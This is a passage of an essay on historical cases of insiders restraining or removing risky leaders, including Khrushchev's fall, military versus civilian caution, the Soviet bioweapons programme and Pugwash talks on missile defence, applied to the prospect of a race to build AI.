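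Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that often, and perhaps usually, a contemplated coup never happens because the leader acts first. Counting coups therefore understates both how often insiders frighten a leader and how often he removes them.

Insiders may also remove a leader for reasons other than caution. Argentina's junta overthrew General Roberto Viola in 1981. Frantz and Ezrow report that it did so because Viola had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. His successor, General Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands four months later.

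In the United States, insiders have a narrow legal route to stopping a president. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to do his job. If he disputes this, they need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to keep him from resuming his powers. That is a higher bar than removal by impeachment, which needs a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. The amendment's drafters were thinking of illness, and a healthy president who takes a terrible risk is not obviously "unable".

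### Do restrained autocrats start fewer conflicts?

If insiders can restrain a leader, autocrats who face strong insiders should start fewer conflicts than other autocrats. Jessica Weeks (2012) tested this in *Strongmen and Straw Men*. For each pair of states in each year from 1946 to 1999, she asked whether one started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the other.

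Weeks sorted autocracies by two questions, building on data that Barbara Geddes had collected. The first was how personal the leader's rule was, judged for example by whether high office depended on his favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. The second was whether soldiers or civilians ran the regime. This gives four types:

| Type | Who rules | Can insiders punish the leader? | Disputes started |
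|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilians, with power shared | Yes | About as many as democracies |
| Junta | Officers, with power shared | Yes | More than machines |
| Boss | A civilian, alone | Hardly | More than machines |
| Strongman | An officer, alone | Hardly | More than machines |

Machines differed from the other three types by a statistically significant margin. Weeks found no significant difference between machines and democracies, even though no one in a machine is accountable to voters.

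Weeks argues that civilian officials in a machine can remove a leader who starts a foolish war, and have good reason to, since the war would hurt them too. Officers in a junta can also remove their leader, but they learn in their careers to see threats everywhere and to regard force as a normal response. Bosses and strongmen have nobody to fear at home after a defeat. Weeks adds that men who fight their way to personal power tend to be unusually ambitious and used to violence.

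This is discouraging for a foreign government hoping for help from a rival's generals, because the insiders who seem to restrain leaders are civilians, while the generals command the troops. It also supports Gallagher and Hanson's complaint that you cannot infer what a coalition's members want from its size.

The last part of her explanation makes the rest harder to test. If violent men become personalist rulers, their regimes would start more conflicts even if insiders never restrained anyone, and a study of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of the leader's character from the effect of insiders' restraint. The study also measures only how often disputes begin. A party committee that keeps its leader out of border clashes in ordinary years might still fail to stop him once he has staked his career on one large gamble, which is the case that matters for AI.

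Strong insiders could even make a leader less willing to back down. Frantz and Ezrow assume that a leader who retreats from a public threat will suffer at home. They expect military rulers, who are the easiest to remove, to make the most believable threats, so that their opponents give way and fewer of their disputes escalate. This is consistent with Weeks's result, because juntas could start more disputes and escalate fewer of them. But it means that insiders may punish a leader for backing down from a dispute as well as for starting one. A ruler who has promised his party victory in an AI race might find it very hard to announce a pause.

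A type is also a crude description of a regime whose leader is gaining power. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2018) treat personalism as a matter of degree and score it every year using eight signs, such as whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether the party's executive committee merely approves his decisions. Such a scale can show a regime drifting from committee rule to one-man rule even when its party and constitution stay the same. A foreign government that relied on the regime's label from ten years earlier might be appealing to a committee that no longer decides anything.

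### The removal of Khrushchev, October 1964

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had civilian rulers, a powerful party and a Presidium that could dismiss the country's leader. It still put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the Presidium dismissed Khrushchev two years later.

Some of the charges against Khrushchev were that he took reckless risks. In a report prepared for the party's Central Committee, Presidium member Polyansky (1964) accused him of "adventurism". He wrote that Khrushchev's missiles had brought the world "to the brink of a nuclear war" and had badly frightened Khrushchev himself. Polyansky also feared a repetition, because Khrushchev had recently proposed a mutual assistance treaty with Cuba and had said that those who called it reckless could go to hell.

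On Berlin, Khrushchev's critics complained that he had given the Western powers deadlines to leave the city, failed to frighten them, and then let the deadlines pass, which damaged Soviet prestige.

But the same report attacked him for how the Cuban crisis ended. The Soviet Union had accepted every American condition, including "humiliating inspections" of its ships, and the Cubans felt abandoned. A successor who read this could conclude that he should not take such risks, or that he should not back down after taking one.

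According to his son Sergei's memoir, which Time published as *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Khrushchev replied that somebody's memory must be failing, because the Presidium had made all these decisions collectively, by majority vote. He was right about Cuba. The Presidium had approved the missiles, and Polyansky was a member at the time.

Most of the other grievances were domestic. Khrushchev had split the party's local organisations into industrial and agricultural halves, so many officials lost part of their territory. After a disastrous harvest in 1963, the country had to buy grain abroad. He had also cut the armed forces and bullied his colleagues in public. NZPA-Reuter reported from Moscow that officials were circulating a 40-page document with 29 charges, including errors over China, Cuba and Suez. The Soviet justifications that the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka went through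 before his own Central Committee were also mainly domestic, according to the Wilson Center's *Stenographic Protocol of the II Plenary Session of the Central Committee* (1964). They included the favours Khrushchev did for his family, above all his use of his son-in-law as an envoy.

Tompson, in *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev*, thinks that the Berlin and Cuba crises damaged Khrushchev's authority but that his manner of leading triggered his removal, because the elite had come to see him as unmanageable. The historian Joseph Torigian, quoted in *Historiography of Khrushchev and 'The Thaw'*, argues more narrowly that Khrushchev's deputies put up with broken promises and setbacks for years and moved against him only when they feared he was about to end their careers. This fits selectorate theory, because supporters lose their reason to stay loyal once they expect the leader to drop them.

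If Torigian is right, the case is weak evidence for the strategy. The men who removed Khrushchev had lived through the Cuban crisis, knew far more about it than any foreign warning could have told them, and still kept him in office for two more years.

Leonid Brezhnev, the party secretary who would succeed Khrushchev, organised his removal with Nikolai Podgorny, another secretary. They brought in Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, and Vladimir Semichastny, its current head. Over several months they sounded out members of the Central Committee one by one, and late in the plot won over the defence minister. In October, while Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea, they called him back to Moscow to discuss agriculture. Semichastny met him at the airport. His colleagues denounced him in the Presidium for two days, and he gave in without a fight. The Central Committee confirmed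 his removal on 14 October.

The 1964 plotters had learned from a failed attempt in June 1957, when a majority of the Presidium voted to remove Khrushchev but he insisted that only the Central Committee could do that. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, used military aircraft to bring the committee's members to Moscow. According to Russian Life (2020), he told them that the army could crush Khrushchev's opponents even if the committee sided with them. Khrushchev won the vote. Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, also credits the party secretary Ekaterina Furtseva with an unacknowledged part in the victory. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov a few months later, so Zhukov was no longer in office in 1964. That year, the plotters secured the Central Committee's support before confronting Khrushchev in the Presidium.

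Their control of the KGB probably mattered as much, since the people who should have told Khrushchev about the plot were part of it. A former KGB guard still told Sergei about it weeks before Khrushchev was removed, but according to Time, Khrushchev at first dismissed the story as nonsense.

The plot against Khrushchev could easily have failed. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, uses newly available archives to show that the plotters thought their move very risky, that its timing mattered, and that Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures. Torigian rejects the usual view that unpopular policies made the fall inevitable. Losing had at least become less dangerous since Stalin's time, and insiders who expect mild treatment if they lose can take risks that Stalin's insiders could not. The losers of 1957 kept their lives and received minor posts, and Khrushchev himself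 retired on a pension.

No evidence suggests that a foreign government arranged any of this. American officials were guessing at why Khrushchev fell. An analysis in *Khrushchev's Downfall and Its Consequences, October 1964*, a collection of United States government documents, suggested that the cause might have been his latest attempt to move resources from heavy industry and the military to farming and consumer goods. At the end of December the CIA (1964) was still sorting through rumours, some of them "questionable or even absurd", and could not identify any account as clearly authentic.

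The new leaders also continued the competition that had tempted Khrushchev to gamble. He had sent missiles to Cuba partly because the Soviet Union had so few that could reach the United States from its own territory. His successors spent heavily on building such missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

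## Whether officers, officials and scientists are more cautious than leaders

Most of the Presidium members who condemned Khrushchev's recklessness in 1964 had approved sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. A foreign government that appeals to a rival's insiders hopes they will be more cautious than the Presidium was then. It is easiest to check whether military officers are, because political scientists have spent decades recording who favored which wars.

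### Officers as advisers and as rulers

The argument for military caution is that soldiers know what war is like and suffer its consequences. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, trace it to Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1957 that "the military man rarely favors war". In a war, an officer's own men die, a defeat can end his career, and he often thinks that civilians underestimate the harm.

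Scott Sagan, in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994), gives reasons to expect officers to be less cautious than leaders. People who think war is likely are more inclined to join the army, and military training strengthens the belief. Officers learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces and leave the political aftermath to others. They also prefer offensive plans, because an attacker chooses the time and place and can follow a script, while a defender has to improvise. An officer who thinks war is coming anyway may want to fight it while his side is ahead. He could reason the same way about an AI system he expects the rival to build.

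In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, Betts compared the advice of American officers and civilians in twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, including those over Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Horowitz and Stam re-analysed his data, leaving out commanders in the field, and found that the remaining senior officers were no keener than civilians to send troops or go to war, but were keener to escalate once a war had begun. Betts also found that officers had the most influence when they advised against using force.

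Two crises of that period show how much the answer can vary. In the spring of 1954, when a French garrison was about to fall at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted American air strikes. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, opposed them because he expected that his ground troops would have to follow. President Eisenhower did not intervene. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs urged President Kennedy to bomb and invade Cuba, but he chose a blockade. Americans learned only much later that the Soviet troops on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy was more cautious than his generals, so a Soviet appeal to them would have gone to the people who favored an attack.

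Gelpi and Feaver (2002) found a pattern much like Betts's over a longer period, from 1816 to 1992. When veterans made up a larger share of the executive branch and Congress, the United States started fewer militarised disputes, but it used more force once a dispute began. In *Choosing Your Battles*, which covers 111 cases, Feaver and Gelpi report that civilian leaders who had never served were more likely than officers or veterans to advocate force. According to a 2006 review of the book, civilians were more willing to fight for human rights, while officers preferred the traditional aims of the Cold War. Beating a rival great power to a decisive technology is a traditional aim, so an officer who opposes humanitarian interventions may still support an AI race.

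All of this evidence comes from one democracy. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004), the first quantitative test across many countries, found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start conflicts than states under civilian control. Weeks's later finding that juntas start more disputes than civilian party regimes is consistent with this.

Horowitz and Stam looked at leaders' own careers instead. They coded the military background of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and estimated how often leaders of each kind started a militarised dispute, allowing for the country's power, its regime and recent challenges from abroad:

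| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

Service without combat raised the chance by about 55% compared with no service. Horowitz and Stam suggest that such men are comfortable using force but haven't learned how much harm it does.

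Combat did not have this sobering effect everywhere. In a separate model, Horowitz and Stam distinguished the most autocratic states from the rest. For leaders who had never been rebels, service without combat added about 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a dispute in those autocracies, and combat experience added about 8. In other states neither made a noticeable difference. They attribute this to selection, since an autocracy in which men rise by violence promotes officers who drew aggressive lessons from combat. In the United States, the relatively cautious Eisenhower became president rather than Curtis LeMay, the air force chief who, with other service chiefs, urged Kennedy to attack Cuba.

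The studies examine officers in different positions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Betts studied officers who advised civilians, Sechser studied regimes in which officers ruled, and Horowitz and Stam studied former soldiers who had become heads of state. Sechser tested the idea that officers have strong reasons to promote the use of force but hold back when civilians can punish them for failure. If this is right, their caution depends on civilian control. A foreign government could then reasonably ask generals to advise a leader against a gamble, but it would be unwise to expect them to govern cautiously after overthrowing him.

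None of these studies measures how officers advise a civilian autocrat, which is what a foreign government most needs to know. The German cases are mixed. In 1917, generals and admirals pressed for the gamble on unrestricted submarine warfare. In the early Nazi years, according to Huntington, generals discouraged some of Hitler's adventures, and he eventually replaced them.

### Scientists who promoted dangerous weapons

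Scientists have split over dangerous weapons even when they knew the same facts. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised the American government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for one, and President Truman sided with them in January 1950. Soviet physicists such as Andrei Sakharov later warned their own leaders about nuclear dangers, but a Soviet biochemist of the same period encouraged those leaders to pursue dangerous weapons.

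In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Around then, the protein chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was trying to interest the Soviet leadership in genetic engineering. Soviet biology had fallen far behind. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had won Stalin over with doctored data on crop yields, and until 1964 the state suppressed genetics in favour of his theories. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to advertise it as a weapon. He could tell the leadership that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new pathogens.

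Ovchinnikov was well placed to make that argument. He joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, and in the early 1970s was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum calling biological weapons based on the new techniques vital to national defence. He is said to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal.

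The Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), congressional testimony by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning these weapons, which had no provision for inspections. The programme violated the treaty for about twenty years. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was the programme's second-ranking manager, recalls that it eventually spread over more than forty sites and involved nearly every important government institution, including the Academy of Sciences.

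Ovchinnikov seems to have had little personal interest in the weapons. Several scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas said he saw the weapons as a way to gain political power and steer money to colleagues he favoured. A scientist with such motives can be dangerous without being drawn to risk, and Ovchinnikov would have learned nothing new from a warning that they were terrible weapons.

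The evidence for Ovchinnikov's role is second-hand. The documents are still secret, and the account of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the programme's first defector, who heard about it from friends and never read it. The former weapons scientists nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate, but they did not have the clearance to see how the decision was made. Zilinskas also stresses that the armed forces' General Staff made the final decision, and that its main proponent was a general, Yefim Smirnov. The expansion might have happened without Ovchinnikov. Still, the most prominent scientist close to the decision pushed for the weapons, as did a general.

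Ovchinnikov would have looked like an ideal contact to a Western government hoping to encourage restraint. He published well, knew many Western colleagues and had influence with Brezhnev. Zilinskas thinks he probably learned about genetic engineering from those colleagues. A government can use scientific exchange to warn a rival's scientists, but they can also learn from it what has become possible.

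In 1974 the defence ministry offered Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly for basic research. According to The Guardian (2001), he understood the laboratory's purpose only after it was running. Although he had never wanted to build weapons, he did not defect to Britain until 1989, about fifteen years after the offer.

How a leader treats his scientists affects both their loyalty and the weapons he gets. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that the main obstacle to building a bomb is usually poor management. Scientists work well when politicians respect their professional judgment, and badly when a ruler bullies them, plays them off against each other or demands impossible deadlines. By his count, successful projects that began before 1970 took roughly seven years, and later ones, often in countries with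 weaker institutions, took roughly seventeen. Iraq jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of its leading nuclear physicists, for more than a year, and he later ran its uranium enrichment program. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. In 1949 Stalin reportedly told Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the Soviet bomb project, to leave the physicists in peace because "we can always shoot them later", and called off a campaign against modern physics.

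If Hymans is right, the scientists with the best reasons to desert a leader tend to work for the leaders least likely to succeed. A ruler who gives his AI researchers money, freedom and respect will get a better system sooner, and they will have less reason to listen to foreign appeals. But frightened scientists may hide a bad test result that respected ones could report. With a technology that could escape control, bullying scientists may therefore delay the project but make the system more dangerous once it works.

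### Why bad news does not reach the top

Ministers and senior officials depend on what their subordinates report. An official may lose his post for reporting that a favourite project is failing and may be promoted for reporting progress, even if the truth comes out years later. Officials therefore start withholding bad news well below the level of Frantz and Ezrow's dependent advisers, who keep quiet to please a dictator.

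The losses add up. Suppose the engineers on an AI project think there is a 20% chance of losing control of it, and each of four levels of management cuts the estimate by a quarter before passing it on. The ministers then hear about 6%. The officer who was safe under any successor would accept a risk of up to 10%, so he would not object to 6%, but he would oppose the project if he heard the engineers' figure. The people with power are sincerely unworried because the estimate that reaches them is too low, and the engineers who know the danger have no power to act on it.

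China's Great Leap Forward is the worst example. In 1958 local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real harvest was about 200 million. The state then based its share of the grain on the inflated figures. In July 1959 the defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, described some of the problems in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The campaign against Peng's supposed followers showed officials across the country that they could be punished for honesty, and they went back to reporting success during a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

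Democracies have milder versions of the problem. In *Dereliction of duty*, McMaster criticises the generals and admirals who kept silent while President Johnson took the United States into the Vietnam War. Under Kennedy and Johnson, intelligence analysts who wrote gloomy reports on the war risked being left out of important meetings, while those who confirmed what officials already believed got more access.

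Officials pass on bad news about the enemy much more readily than bad news about their own projects, because it brings in money. Zilinskas notes that Soviet military intelligence often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American strength, which the generals passed to the Politburo to win funds for the weapons they wanted. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, years after Nixon had ended the American programme, though some of the scientists found the briefings crude. A leader informed this way overestimates his rival's project and underestimates the danger of his own, and both errors encourage him to race.

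The best argument for warning insiders from abroad is that a foreign scientist's evidence does not pass through four levels of nervous managers. Because domestic warnings are filtered this way, a foreign government cannot assume that senior officials privately share its fears.

### What predicts caution

Knowledge of the particular danger seems to make people more careful, at least in some settings. Horowitz and Stam's result for combat experience outside autocracies fits this, as does Ridgway's advice in 1954, since he had commanded troops in Korea. Outsiders can easily mistake rank or fame for this kind of knowledge. Marshal Biryuzov commanded the Soviet missile forces, but he wrongly reported that palm trees would hide the missiles in Cuba. Similarly, a country's most senior computer scientist may know very little about how AI systems fail.

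Even people who have experienced an accident directly may decide only to handle the danger differently. In 1937, according to Zilinskas, the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow to report on his vaccine and infected two others. All three died. The Kremlin decided that the institute endangered the capital and moved it to an island. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, but the Soviet weapons programme continued for more than a decade.

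A person's stake in the project is harder to judge, because interested people often argue from principle. In October 1949 American admirals told Congress that using atomic bombs against cities was immoral and militarily unsound. The air force was then winning the budget for that mission, and the government had just cancelled the navy's new aircraft carrier. A foreign observer who heard only the testimony might have taken the admirals for a peace party within the armed forces. By 1960 the navy had its own submarine-launched nuclear missiles, which were too inaccurate for most targets other than cities. Some of the admirals of 1949 were surely sincere. To judge whether an insider's caution would last, an outsider would have to know whether the insider would still urge it if his own institute or service received the money.

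People with a large stake in the project will not always defend it. Someone who has spent ten years on it may be the first to notice that it is going wrong, and may care most about not being responsible for a disaster.

In the illustrative table of risk thresholds, the third predictor, an insider's position after the leader falls, decided who would oppose the gamble. Outsiders can see an insider's rank, but not the personal ties and promises that would save or ruin him. Even an internationally famous Soviet scientist, who might have seemed safe under any leader, depended on patrons who could fall too, because the party had to approve appointments down to the heads of laboratories.

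Apparent favourites are just as hard to judge. Khrushchev had advanced Brezhnev's career for decades and made Semichastny head of the KGB in 1961. An outsider who ranked Khrushchev's supporters by loyalty in 1963 would probably have put both men near the top.

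## Pugwash and the limits on missile defence, 1957–1972

From 1957, Western scientists who wanted to warn Soviet colleagues about a dangerous weapon could meet them privately at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Pugwash is the best-known example of *Track II dialogue*, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival states, often with their governments' knowledge. Advocates of such talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists often cite Pugwash as a precedent.

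Missile defence is the strongest case that Pugwash changed a rival's policy. In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, defended anti-missile systems at a meeting with President Johnson. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two small anti-missile systems.

### How Pugwash worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a far larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the conferences to the alarm that followed. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Ten of its eleven signatories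 eventually won a Nobel Prize. Only one of the eleven, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the communist bloc.

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 on the estate of Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. A small Continuing Committee with British, American and Soviet members then ran the conferences and invited people as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Participants talked in private, and afterwards the organisers published a statement of findings and recommendations without saying who had argued what. By 1962 the annual conference had grown to 175 people.

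Soviet scientists needed party approval to accept an invitation to a meeting abroad. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) follows one such request using files from the archive of the party's Central Committee. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's secretary general, wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences to propose a meeting in Geneva about the technical disputes holding up a nuclear test ban. Three weeks later the Academy's president and a colleague asked the Central Committee to let them send a delegation. The Committee's Secretariat, one of the most powerful bodies in the country, had the request on its agenda on 23 February.

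The Soviet government also monitored what its delegates said. In the early years it hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and a delegate who strayed too far from the official line could lose his place. But Western scientists would stop taking him seriously if he never strayed from it. At least one Soviet participant worked for the KGB.

Many people in the West therefore suspected that Pugwash was a Soviet instrument. The staff of a US Senate subcommittee published a hostile analysis of it in 1961. By then the organisers had stopped taking Eaton's money, because much of the American public regarded his campaign against war as pro-Soviet. Kraft and colleagues cite later critics who thought that scientists campaigning for arms control unwittingly served Soviet foreign policy, and a political scientist who doubted in 1971 that conferences with official communist delegations were consistently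 non-governmental. Western governments had mixed motives too. The historian John Krige has claimed that intelligence gathering played a part in the scientific exchanges under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

The suspicion was reasonable, but the close official supervision also made Pugwash a very good place for a foreign government to get an argument to the Soviet leadership. A delegate whom the party trusted enough to send abroad was unlikely to be a secret opponent of the leadership, but his colleagues and superiors would want to know what the Americans had told him.

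### Paul Doty's study group

It is hard to change someone's mind about nuclear strategy at a conference of 175 people. The Americans wanted a smaller group that would meet repeatedly, and began to organise one in 1961. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty took over as chairman in 1963 and the Ford Foundation funded the group. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured its cooperation. The group first met, off the record, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964 and continued until 1975.

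The Americans in this group were well-connected private citizens. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* (SADS was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study) lists several who had advised presidents, including Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. Doty told his Soviet hosts that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, although its members spoke only for themselves.

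He also reported to Washington. In a letter to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, Doty (1967) wrote that the group had always kept Washington closely informed. In December 1967, before a trip to Moscow, the group met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that nearly all the Russia specialists present thought the most useful result would be bringing the Soviets to official talks.

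### Why defences might speed up the arms race

The case against missile defence is harder to grasp than the case against bombs, because a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles seems harmless. American scientists had two objections to missile defence.

One argument against missile defence concerned the arms race. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and believes that all of them must be able to get through to deter an attack. Its rival builds a defence that might stop anywhere from 100 to 300 warheads. Cautious planners assume the worst and build 300 more, for a total of 500. If the defence stops only 100, then 400 get through, twice as many as the rival faced before it built the defence.

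The Moscow system had roughly this effect. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command responded by planning massive nuclear strikes on the anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

The other objection was that missile defence could encourage a first strike in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's missiles. The victim can fire back only the remaining 200, and the attacker's defence stops them all. Without the defence, those 200 missiles would land on the attacker, which should be enough to deter an attack. With it, whichever side fires first may escape retaliation, and each side knows that the other can work this out.

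### From rejection to treaty

In January 1964 the Americans raised the subject both officially and unofficially. On 16 January William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's recollection that Foster thought both countries could give up large anti-missile systems, and estimated that one would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Later that month, at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence would affect the arms race.

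Timerbaev (2023), then a Soviet diplomat, recalls that similar American appeals reached a deputy foreign minister and well-known Soviet scholars in the Pugwash movement. His superior told him to collect them all. The foreign ministry therefore treated American appeals to scientists and to diplomats as parts of a single approach.

The Soviet delegates at Udaipur were unconvinced. Their country was already building a defence around Moscow and planned to strike American forces first if war seemed certain. A defence would clearly be useful against whatever survived that strike. In October 1964 Major General Nikolai Talensky, who also attended Pugwash meetings, argued in a Soviet journal that anti-missile systems were purely defensive and good for peace.

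By most accounts, Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical in January 1964. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. His is the best-documented change of mind in this history, and the evidence comes largely from two American scientists who met him before and after it.

If Millionshchikov passed the argument on, it had not persuaded Prime Minister Kosygin by 1967. That June, Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, and McNamara explained to Kosygin why defences would lead both sides to build more missiles. As McNamara later told it, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a light defence of its own, mainly against China.

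By then Millionshchikov had been trying for about a year to bring the Doty group to Moscow. He had expected to invite it in late 1966 but failed to get permission, which he blamed on the fighting in Vietnam. Permission came in the autumn of 1967. Doty told McNamara he had heard that Kosygin himself had approved the idea. Official talks were unlikely to begin before the American election of 1968, but scientists could start on the technical questions at once. Doty admitted that he could not be sure how his channel connected with decision-makers in Moscow.

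### Three days in December 1967

The group met at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), a confidential record of the talks, shows in unusual detail how such an argument went. Ten Soviet academicians and other experts met seven Americans, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. About a dozen other people, including Soviet officials, came and went at the back of the room without taking part.

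Doty argued that each side erred on the side of caution in judging the other's plans and overreacted, so both grew stronger but less safe. Ruina added that American opponents of missile defence had difficulty making their case while the Soviet Union was building one. George Rathjens gave the most concrete example, saying that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads each in response to Soviet defences, and that this might be an overreaction.

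The Soviets raised objections. Alexander Shchukin, an expert on radio engineering, said he disagreed if the Americans meant that missile defence had triggered the multiple warheads. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wondered whether the United States would agree to the deep cuts Wiesner described, since it had refused to sign the convention banning chemical weapons. He also called the Vietnam war a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said all the Soviet participants agreed with him.

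The agenda the Soviets brought to the meeting already included ways of reducing anti-missile systems and "keeping them thin". This differed greatly from Kosygin's position at Glassboro six months earlier. The historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, after hearing a very different view at Udaipur. Wiesner admitted that the Soviets had been asking for this for some time and that the Americans had been only beginning to think about missile defence in 1964. Histories that describe Americans teaching Soviet scientists about nuclear strategy tend to leave out this change in the American position.

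Wiesner also suggested that if the participants agreed that talks on both kinds of weapon were urgent, they could tell their governments so.

In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister said his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. Shchukin was a member of the Soviet delegation, and Kissinger, now President Nixon's national security adviser, directed American policy. In 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each side to a defence of its capital. The Soviets quickly accepted, but the Nixon administration had second thoughts because Congress was unlikely to pay for a defence of Washington.

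Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country one anti-missile site around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. They cut this to one site each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Evangelista's argument

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that the scientists mattered, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He shows that Soviet Pugwash participants had access to the few people who made the decisions. Some knew members of the leadership or of the commission that handled arms control. Others answered to senior scientists whom Brezhnev and Kosygin respected, above all Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy. At a Pugwash meeting in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military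 man argued against them, and the disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. The leadership also began to use the scientists' argument, in public and in private, while the scientists were making it.

The physicist von Hippel gives a similar account from the American side in *Arms Control Physics*. He writes that American scientists argued in 1964 that missile defence would not work against a determined opponent. Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich, he says, then helped persuade the Soviet government.

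The argument is weakest on whether the scientists influenced the Politburo. Evangelista found hardly any direct evidence of a scientist urging a leader to limit missile defence. The Soviet state kept such advice secret, so some scientists may still have given it. But much of the other evidence comes from interviews with people such as Doty, Ruina and Rotblat, who had spent years on these meetings and would naturally have liked to think the meetings had worked.

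Evangelista also has a theory about why this might have succeeded in a dictatorship. A centralised state is hard for outsiders to influence because it has few people worth persuading and controls access to them. But once outsiders persuade those few, nobody else can block the policy. He developed the idea from the 1980s contacts over nuclear testing and strategic defences. After 1989, as Soviet politics opened up, activists with foreign ties found it easier to promote their policies but harder to get anyone to carry them out.

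American scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1960s make a good comparison, because they could talk to anybody. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin attacked it in *Scientific American* in March 1968, and others testified before Congress. They still lost in the Senate in August 1969, by a single vote.

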